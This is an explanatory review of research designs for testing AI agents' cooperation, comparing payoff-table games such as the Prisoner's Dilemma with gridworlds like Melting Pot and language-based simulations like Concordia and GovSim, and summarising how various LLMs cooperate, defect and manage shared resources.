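# Complexity ladders: testing AI cooperation from matrix games to rich multi-agent environments

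## One dilemma at three levels of realism

A complexity ladder is a research design for measuring how artificial agents cooperate or come into conflict. Researchers take one incentive structure, meaning how each agent's payoff depends on its own and others' choices, and build several versions of it with increasing realism. The lowest level is usually a table of payoffs, the next a simple simulated world, and the highest a simulation in which the agents talk in ordinary language. Researchers test the same agents at every level to see whether their behaviour carries over. Some agents are programs that learn by trial and error, while many newer ones are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. "Complexity ladder" is a descriptive name, and much of the relevant evidence comes from studies that compare only two levels and don't use the term.

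The Prisoner's Dilemma exists at all three levels. In its simplest form, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect at the same moment, without talking. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

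Game theorists call this a matrix game. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of more than 50 simulated worlds for testing learning agents, places this same table inside a small grid world. Players move around collecting green objects, which stand for cooperation, or red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, the program calculates both players' rewards from the table, using the share of green objects in each player's inventory as that player's probability of cooperating. Everyone starts with one object of each colour, so a player who picks up three more green ones cooperates with probability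 0.8. If that player meets someone with four red objects and one green, the mostly green player gets 0.84 and the mostly red one gets 3.84. Two mostly green players get 2.76 each, and two mostly red players get 1.56 each. These rewards are in the same order as those in the table, but the gaps between them are smaller.

Unlike in the table, the players first have to find the objects. They cannot see each other's inventories, but they can watch what the other collects. In the two-player version, trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode, so a player can respond to a defection later, which is impossible in a single round of the table.

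*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for LLM agents that provides the conversational level. One of its five settings, Reality Show, casts the agents as contestants who play the Prisoner's Dilemma and two related games. They discuss strategy in English, then commit to a decision. A program called the game master reads what each agent intends to do, determines what happens and tells the agents what they observe. The agents have memories and personalities, and they can make promises and break them. Smith and colleagues did not build Reality Show to match the gridworld, so the three versions are only a rough example of a complexity ladder.

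The match is closer for another dilemma, the overfishing of a shared lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons the lake is dead. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake every month without depleting the stock. GovSim also applies the same arithmetic to a pasture grazed by sheep and a river polluted by factories.

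Later papers remove parts of this setup. *Theory of Scene* (2026) keeps the three stories but removes the discussion between agents. *Kant-Q* (2026) removes language and gives the fishery to simple learning programs, which choose from eight catches between 0 and 50 tons. With a learning rule that picks one action for all agents, each agent catches 120 tons over twelve months, which is exactly the 10 tons a month per agent that the lake can sustain.

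### What makes a game a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which individual incentives can lead to an outcome worse for everyone than mutual cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the conditions in terms of four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the table above R is 3, P is 1, T is 5 and S is 0. A two-player matrix game is a social dilemma when all of the following hold:

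1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. Players have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

The third condition is the least obvious. If T were 7 in the table above, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation, so mutual cooperation would no longer be the best joint plan. The fourth condition creates the dilemma, since without greed or fear no player could gain by defecting.

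Greed and fear also distinguish the three standard games. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can go after a hare alone. A hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who will turn up, so the only reason to desert is fear that the partner won't. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Greed tempts a driver to keep going if the other will swerve, but if the other won't, swerving is better than crashing. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. The table below uses the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues for Stag Hunt and Chicken, and those from the opening example for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

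| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect | Nash equilibria | Pareto optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Greed and fear | Both defect | Every outcome except both defecting |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear | Both cooperate; both defect | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed | One cooperates, the other defects | Every outcome except both defecting |

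A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A Pareto optimum is an outcome that nobody can improve on for one player without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is also the only outcome that is not a Pareto optimum, which is why the game has attracted so much attention. The Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium and a bad one, so the players' problem is trust. In Chicken the two equilibria in the table are both Pareto optima, and the players' problem is who gives way. (Stag Hunt and Chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both players cooperate half the time at random. With these payoffs it earns them 2 each on average, less than mutual cooperation in either game.)

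Researchers therefore can't interpret a defection without knowing which game the agents were playing. An agent that defects in the Stag Hunt may doubt that its partner will cooperate, while an agent that defects in Chicken may be trying to take advantage of its partner.

### Markov games, gridworlds and language simulations

In a Markov game, unlike a single matrix game, one choice can affect the situation in which the next is made. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the players' joint action, and a reward for each player. A matrix game is the special case with a single state. In the fishery, the state is the number of tons of fish in the lake. The players care about their total reward over time, but later rewards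 count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by a discount factor raised to the power t. Leibo and colleagues used a factor of 0.99, so a point 100 steps away was worth about 0.37 of a point now.

In a game with many steps, cooperation is a property of a player's policy rather than of a single move. A policy is the rule a player uses to pick an action from what it observes. Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when its cooperative and defecting policies, played against each other, produce payoffs that meet the four conditions.

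A gridworld is a Markov game set on a board of cells. Beattie (2020) compares the moving parts to chess pieces in *DeepMind Lab2D*, which describes a widely used engine for building such worlds. Designers have plenty of freedom even at this level. The Prisoner's Dilemma in *Melting Pot 2.0* uses a 23 by 15 grid, while *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) uses an 8 by 8 grid for the same kind of game.

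In a language simulation, agents act and talk in natural language, and a program or a language model decides what happens. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) uses Concordia, the software behind the Reality Show setting. In Concordia, agents and the game master exchange only text, and the game master also tracks some hard quantities, such as each agent's money. The categories overlap. GovSim is a language simulation, but its creators also describe it as a Markov game interleaved with free dialogue.

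Language simulations differ in how precisely they define payoffs. In GovSim, an agent's reward is the number of tons it catches. In the Concordia contest, a language model assigned scores based on how events turned out, which makes it harder to say that the incentives in such a setting match those in a payoff table.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

When a group of agents empties the lake in the first month, the cause may be poor reasoning rather than greed. In the 2024 tests by Piatti and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, and most of the other models lost it within two months on average. Piatti and colleagues attributed most of these failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of a catch on the group. The models' skill at forming beliefs about other agents had a correlation of 0.83 with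 how long the resource survived. The correlation does not prove that poor reasoning was the whole cause, and these models are now far behind the best, but the results are a reason not to infer motives from outcomes alone.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, or disposition, as what it tends to do. A disposition covers what an agent would do in untested situations as well as tested ones. The Foundation's examples include spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness. The Foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because an agent that cooperates in every Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit and few people would want to deploy it.

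More capability generally helps with a task, but an agent can have too much of a disposition as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) turns that idea into a statistical model in which success is likely only when a disposition falls within a range that suits the task. The paper tests this on six families of LLMs, using prompts to strengthen or weaken each LLM's dispositions. Dispositions estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and dispositions together predicted it better than either did alone. None of the four dispositions studied was cooperativeness (one was a preference for red over blue), so the result is encouraging for the general approach but provides little evidence about social dilemmas.

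### Easy to interpret, or close to deployment

Simple games are easy to interpret but barely resemble the settings where people will use AI agents. Rich simulations are closer to those settings, but it is hard to tell why anything happens in them. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, argues that results from toy games are hard to generalise, and that in complex scenarios it is difficult to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

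Researchers here are trading off internal validity (whether a study has identified the cause of what it observed) against external validity (whether the finding holds for other subjects, tasks and settings). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes both terms from a standard framework by Shadish, Cook and Campbell and applies them to trials of how AI tools affect people's performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) applies them to tests of the agents themselves, and adds that the distinction between them depends on the assumptions behind the test.

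Suppose a researcher raises T from 5 to 5.5 in the payoff table, changes nothing else, and the agents defect more often. With enough repetitions, the researcher can be confident that the higher payoff caused the change. But the researcher still wouldn't know whether two purchasing agents working for rival companies would react to a better temptation in the same way. If an agent in Reality Show defects after a long conversation, the cause is harder to identify, because the agent may have distrusted its partner, played up to its assigned personality, or lost track of the conversation. Smith and colleagues faced this problem when their agents got distracted from the task, made selfish decisions and lost sight of their goals. The researchers often attributed such failures to the limits of the small language model that all contestants had to use.

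Tests that use payoff tables can lack internal validity. According to the LessWrong essay, classic games probably occur in the training data of LLMs, so an agent may be repeating what it has read about the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of responding to the payoffs. Realistic simulations can also lack external validity. Several contestants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored markedly higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones.

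Researchers can deal with the problem in four broad ways. They can stay with small games, varying one thing at a time and comparing the agents with known solutions and human players, as in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025). They can work mainly in rich environments and test agents with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations, as Smith and colleagues do. They can measure properties of the agents, such as trustworthiness or spite, and separately study how those properties affect what happens when agents meet, as the LessWrong essay proposes. Or they can build a complexity ladder, keeping the incentives the same at each level and testing where the agents' behaviour changes.

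## The case for small controlled games

In a matrix game, the researcher sets every payoff and can compare the agents' choices with the equilibria. The researcher can easily change one number or one sentence at a time, and a study can run many thousands of rounds because each takes only a short query to a language model. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) argues for using such games by analogy with behavioural economics, which has long studied people through tightly controlled games with well-understood theory.

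In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used this control to measure each model's strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model for its opening move and for its next move after each of the four possible results of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. These 250 short queries give five probabilities of cooperating, which form a complete strategy for a player that remembers one round. The researchers can then calculate how the strategy would do against any opponent, including ones the model has never played.

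Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cooperated in every situation except one. If it had cooperated and the other player had defected, it always defected in the next round. With the payoffs in the table at the start of this report, a player who always defects against this strategy alternates between 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so in a game that never ends the defector gains nothing. But if each round has even a 1% chance of being the last, the defector does better than a cooperator because the 5 comes before the 1, and the strategy is no longer a Nash equilibrium. Pal and colleagues raised the chance of ending from 1% to 50% and Claude's strategy stayed the same, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative in some situations, as theory predicts. It would be very hard to get a result this exact from a conversation in Reality Show.

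### Selfish play and failed turn-taking

Akata and colleagues had five LLMs play 1,224 games against each other, each lasting ten rounds. The games came from six families, all with two players and two actions. A model's score was the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned. GPT-4, the best of the five, scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome and 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family. It scored 0.80 in a family that includes the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one.

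GPT-4 scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma by being unforgiving, so its high score didn't mean that it cooperated. When an opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The models knew that the game would last ten rounds, which makes constant defection the equilibrium.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the same inflexibility lowered GPT-4's score. When both players chose the same option, the player who preferred it scored 10 points and the other scored 7. When they chose differently, neither scored. People often solve this game by taking turns. Against a scripted partner that alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched in only half of the ten rounds and scored 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85.

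To find out why, Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. From the fifth round it predicted the alternation correctly, but it didn't act on its predictions. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate. The same prompt also improved coordination with human partners in an experiment with 195 people. These models are long out of date and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment separated a failure to predict a partner's moves from a failure to act on the prediction, which researchers often can't do in a richer setting.

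### Similar in competition, far apart in cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the same style of prompt to test 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were much alike in coordination games, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06, and in games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons, with a coefficient of 0.11. Their competitiveness in games such as auctions also varied little. Cooperation rates, however, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and which developer made a model predicted its rate better than its size or reasoning ability did.

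The models also differed in how they played the last round, when they knew the game was ending and the other player could no longer punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of ten but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds.

The models did not all face the same opponents, which weakens the comparison. Nine of the strongest models, including Opus 4.6, played only against scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and they played each combination once. The other 16 models also played each other, five times per combination. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do, so some of the gap may come from the difference in opponents. That difference can't explain most of the gap between the two extremes, because after a round in which the opponent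 cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

Affonso's comparisons between generations of cheaper models avoid the problem, because those models all faced the same kinds of opponent. OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that tested one version and then upgraded could get an agent that behaves quite differently.

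### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Small games also let researchers change the rules while keeping the agents the same. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of six LLMs to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, and compared four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
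- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see a record of what the new partner did before. In a fuller version they also see what happened to the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a third party, which follows a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

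In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who cooperate throughout expect 10 points each. A player who defects at once, against a partner who then defects for good, expects 3 plus four rounds at 1, or 7. A contract can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

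Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support cooperation in equilibrium if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and reputation includes the fuller history. In practice, the arrangements produced very different results. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become a larger share of the population.

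| Arrangement | Equal shares of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

When no arrangement encouraged cooperation, selection reduced it by removing GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated well. More information about reputation seems to have reduced cooperation, although in theory it should increase it.

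The ranking is less certain than it looks. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the benchmark compares only one or two versions of each arrangement, and that reputation may have done badly because the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging each other's records. The near-universal defection in the first row may also be partly due to the instruction to maximise points. When Pal and colleagues added a similar sentence to their neutral prompt, three of their five models switched to defecting almost all the time.

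### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

All these results would be easier to trust if a payoff table measured only how a model responds to incentives. Standard theory offers a clean test of this. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change how each player ranks the outcomes, the best reply to any move, or the equilibria. It only changes the units, like giving a price in cents instead of euros.

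Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran this test with five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Each model played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The basic payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The main analysis covers 10,000 pairs of players.

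Cooperation changed with the scale in every model. Grok 4.20 varied the most, from 27% at its least cooperative scale to 91% at its most cooperative. GPT-5.4 Nano ranged from 44% to 68%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 68% to 87%, Qwen3 from 40% to 49%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 37% to 45%. Some spread across ten scales would occur by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to estimate how much. No shuffle produced a spread as wide as the real one for four of the models, and only a few did for Claude.

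Grok and GPT became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so, so an average over the five models hides much of the effect. The effect of instructions also depended on the scale. Han and colleagues told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish, and at the two smallest scales all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, this reversed for Claude and Gemini but not for Qwen and Grok.

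The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so the models were responding to more than the payoff table. Theory predicts that scaling the penalties will leave behaviour unchanged only if an agent cares about nothing else. A model influenced by the story or its assigned personality could behave differently at different scales, because those influences don't grow with the numbers. That could explain some of the results but probably not all. For instance, a fixed reluctance to betray an accomplice should matter most when the penalties are tiny, yet Grok defected most at that scale. The largest shifts came with fractional payoffs, so the way models process unfamiliar small numbers may be part of the cause. Han and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the models to maximise a reward, which makes comparisons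 between languages unreliable, though not comparisons between scales within one language.

Results are sensitive to more than payoff scale. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also shift with the format of a personality description, the way a prompt records past rounds, and the wording of the story.

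Defenders of small games reasonably reply that researchers can identify such sensitivities only where everything else is fixed. Han and colleagues note that most changes to a prompt have no agreed correct effect, whereas the predicted effect of rescaling the payoffs is exactly zero, so any change in behaviour counts as a departure from theory. This justifies the method, but it doesn't justify treating a cooperation rate measured with a single payoff table, as many published rates are, as a fact about the model.

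### Games the models have read about

Training data, the concern raised in the LessWrong essay, is another threat to neutrality. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models they tested did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they suspect that the game is overrepresented in the training data. Many researchers try to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, leaves it unnamed and calls the two actions blue and yellow.

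Disguising a game may not stop models from recognising it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules of an unnamed coordination game from an earlier experiment and asked what it reminded them of. Most of the models identified the type of game and the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that a model which behaves like a human player may only be reproducing what it has read about human players. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models also often recognised disguised versions of noughts and crosses and Nim from the rules alone. However, the disguise hardly changed their performance, which the paper takes as a sign of reasoning rather than faulty recall.

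Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), whose experiment Barrie and Törnberg criticised, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognising a game does not explain how a model plays it. In their experiment, a small group of committed agents could overturn a convention the models had already settled on. Agents that were simply following the textbook advice to stick with a successful choice would not have switched. They concede that data leakage may rule out some other tests, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. When they asked about that game informally, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

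*CHBench* (2025) goes further and denies that there is any leak, because a classic game is a class of payoff tables rather than a single item to memorise. It also adds 11 randomly generated games. That addresses memorised answers to a particular table, but a model could still have memorised general advice, such as always defecting when the final round is known. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that models have learned the literature well, but argues that their distinct styles of play show they are doing more than reciting it. Affonso's results partly support this. Models that were presumably all trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma still differ enormously in how often they cooperate, so familiarity alone can't explain their behaviour.

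A more direct check is to change the payoffs until the familiar answer is no longer a good one. Pal and colleagues made cooperating less rewarding in eleven steps. GPT-5 cooperated less and less until it defected almost constantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy until the last step, where cooperation no longer produced any joint gain. Claude's behaviour could come from reciting a favourite strategy or from a strong preference for cooperating. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the payoffs and the names of the actions in two famous games, and found that models had limited sensitivity to the changed incentives.

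In all of these checks, the agents still choose from a payoff table. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the assigned personality, but did not run those conditions at scale, and says that natural-language negotiation remains untested. Someone choosing a purchasing agent can learn from the 38 games that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano behave very differently when choosing between Option J and Option F, but not whether they would still differ in an hour-long contract negotiation, or whether the difference would predict how well either works in a team.

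## The case for rich environments

Researchers who favour rich environments want to test agents under conditions like those of a contract negotiation. A purchasing agent negotiating a contract has no payoff table, and it may lack information about what the other side would accept or how a concession today will affect it next month. It can propose anything it can put into words, the talks may last for weeks, and its counterpart may be an agent it has never dealt with.

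The case for rich environments relies on variety, because no simulation can copy every negotiation an agent will enter. Machine learning researchers usually test a system on examples it wasn't trained on, since it can memorise the ones it has seen. For cooperation, the examples are social situations. If an agent cooperates well in many settings with partners it has never met, we have some reason to expect the same in the next unfamiliar setting. Success in a single payoff table or a single simulation, however detailed, doesn't provide that reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* includes variety in its definition of cooperative intelligence, which is the ability to reach one's own goals in ways that also benefit society, with many kinds of partner and in many environments.

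### Testing agents with strangers

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) developed the method in Melting Pot, the suite of gridworlds that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma with red and green objects. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* introduces it with the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with human drivers and competitors' cars, and traffic also has to flow if every car behaves as they do.

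Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical environment, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents that the researchers trained in advance. The agents under test aren't given the rules of the substrate, but they can practise in it without limit. They meet the background population only in the test itself, when they can no longer train. This guards against a common illusion of progress, in which agents do well only because they trained together and adapted to each other's habits.

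Each player is part of the other players' environment, so researchers can create a new test by swapping the background population, without building a new world. The first version of Melting Pot had over 80 scenarios, and the second, by Agapiou and colleagues, has over 250. The scenarios also vary the mix of players. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them, which tests whether the majority can keep cooperating. In visitor mode, the agents under test are the minority and often have to work out the local conventions and follow them. In a third mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

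In early work, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse in unfamiliar social situations than agents trained to maximise their own reward, possibly because agents that share all their rewards never practise with partners who take advantage of them. A test with only familiar partners could have missed this weakness.

The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the agents under test. This doesn't fully measure cooperation, because an agent can raise its own reward in ways that leave the background players worse off. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also tracking how the background players fare. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the two groups' rewards and, based on that comparison, supports using more than one measure.

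In that contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest*, agents from 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios. It exposed another weakness, because the teams knew the substrates and the winning entry used hand-written rules for each one, as Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the high score*.

### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot's designers built it for agents that learn by trial and error, although language models have since played its gridworlds too. *The Concordia Contest* proposed a successor for language model agents in 2024, and Smith and colleagues report the results. The contest used five environments and kept Melting Pot's split between substrate and background population, as well as its resident and visitor modes. The background characters follow strategies based on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only with those who cooperate.

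| Environment | What the agents do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with discussion before each decision | Contestants can break their promises |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends | Friends prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Each merchant wants a better price, but both lose out if they can't agree |
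| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages | A worker can keep earning while the others strike |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Each village elder also has to satisfy people at home |

Contestants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory and the questions it considered before acting. Everyone had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. After two months of practice on public scenarios, the agents faced 14 hidden ones with different times, places, numbers of players and background characters. Each agent also received a life story that its designers had not seen, so they could not easily write a plan for a particular character. But the five kinds of dilemma stayed the same, so the contest tested how well agents coped with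 new circumstances and partners, and was a much weaker test of how they would handle entirely new kinds of problem.

Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. In their protocol, the designers sort the strategies in each environment into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, and an agent's score depends on the share of players who cooperate together. In their appendix, they write that scores reflected each agent's individual returns, as judged by a language model. The two methods should usually agree, because the designers built most scenarios so that agents could do well only by finding opportunities that benefit everyone. But they also included some uncooperative background characters. An agent that resists exploitation by them protects its own return without adding to the number of cooperators, so the two methods could reward different behaviour.

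The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the designers labelled each environment with the skills they expected it to require. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each went with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them appropriately, so that a cooperative norm survives. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at this, while persuasion was the main skill that set the best agents apart from the baseline.

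The estimates for individual skills are less reliable than the overall pattern. The only two environments that required agents to discourage antisocial behaviour, Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, also required persuasion and calculation. An agent that failed to keep a strike together may have been bad at punishing strikebreakers or at persuading them. The overall scores are also weak evidence about current agents, because Gemma 2 is a small and now old model.

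The final round provides better support for testing with varied partners. The top five agents and the baseline played each other, and the rankings changed considerably. MegaMind, which chooses among several "expert" personalities depending on its opponents, had come first in the hidden scenarios. In the final it came last of the six under Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and fourth under three other ranking methods. The agent that came first under all four methods had been fourth under Elo in the earlier round. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the other agents while keeping its own expected profit in mind. Someone who tested these agents with only one set of partners could easily have picked the wrong one.

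### A fishery with known rules and one with hidden rules

Rich environments still allow controlled experiments. In GovSim, the simulated fishery, Piatti and colleagues changed one feature at a time. When they removed the monthly discussion for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22%. In most of the conversations they examined, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

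Another experiment resembled Melting Pot's resident mode. Four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing of what had happened so far. The resource lasted the full year in five of fifteen runs (33%), compared with eight of fifteen (53%) without the newcomer, a difference that could be chance. Equality, scored so that 100 means every agent's total catch is the same, fell more clearly, from 94 to 72. In one run that went well, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

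The most informative change was one sentence that Piatti and colleagues added to each agent's memory. It gave the correct limit on how much each agent could take, and stated that there would be less of the resource next month if everyone exceeded it. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. This supports their explanation that poor reasoning caused most of the failures. But the sentence also gave the agents a number to copy and hinted at how a considerate agent would behave, so it may have changed their goals as well as their knowledge. Researchers still build on GovSim, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

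GovSim's agents know that the fish double every month, so a capable agent can calculate how much to take. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the agents are villagers who each choose a fishing effort between 0 and 1 without knowing how effort turns into fish or how quickly the fish grow back. Each villager must eat a fixed amount of fish every day. The villagers see each other's efforts and total payoffs, can punish one another, and vote on a shared policy.

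A villager who fishes with effort e catches αeR fish, where R is the number of fish in the lake and α is fishing efficiency. After everyone has fished, the remaining stock R grows by rR(1 − R/K), where r is the growth rate and K is the most fish the lake can hold. Growth is highest when the lake is half full. With K at 300 and r at 0.6, the lake can produce up to 45 fish a round, or 4.5 for each of ten villagers. In a harsher version r is 0.2, and each villager's share falls to 1.5. Someone who knew these formulas could easily calculate a sustainable effort, but they are hidden from the villagers, who have to find it by trial and error.

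Gupta and colleagues hide the rules for two reasons. First, people who share a real resource rarely know exactly how their actions affect it, and they learn from what happens to them and to their neighbours. Second, hiding the formula is meant to stop models from repeating strategies from their training data. This works only in part, because a prompt about villagers who share a lake still resembles the tragedy of the commons. Any model trained on text about it will have learned that it should hold back, but not how much to hold back in this particular lake.

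Gupta and colleagues tested seven models for up to 50 rounds. In the fast-growing lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to 50 rounds, significantly longer than groups of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30. In the harsher lake, many groups collapsed early, and the choice of model explained 6% of the variation in survival time, compared with 28% in the fast-growing lake.

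Hiding the rules makes such results harder to interpret, because the analyst also has to work out what the agents believed. In example policies from the fast-growing lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort, which both described as sustainable. By round 10, DeepSeek-R1's policy had lowered effort to 0.6. GPT-4o's was at 0.8 in round 20 and reached 0.6 by round 30. The written policies suggest that both villages were mistaken about what was sustainable and that DeepSeek-R1's learned faster, though someone who saw only the catches might interpret the same behavior as greed followed by reform.

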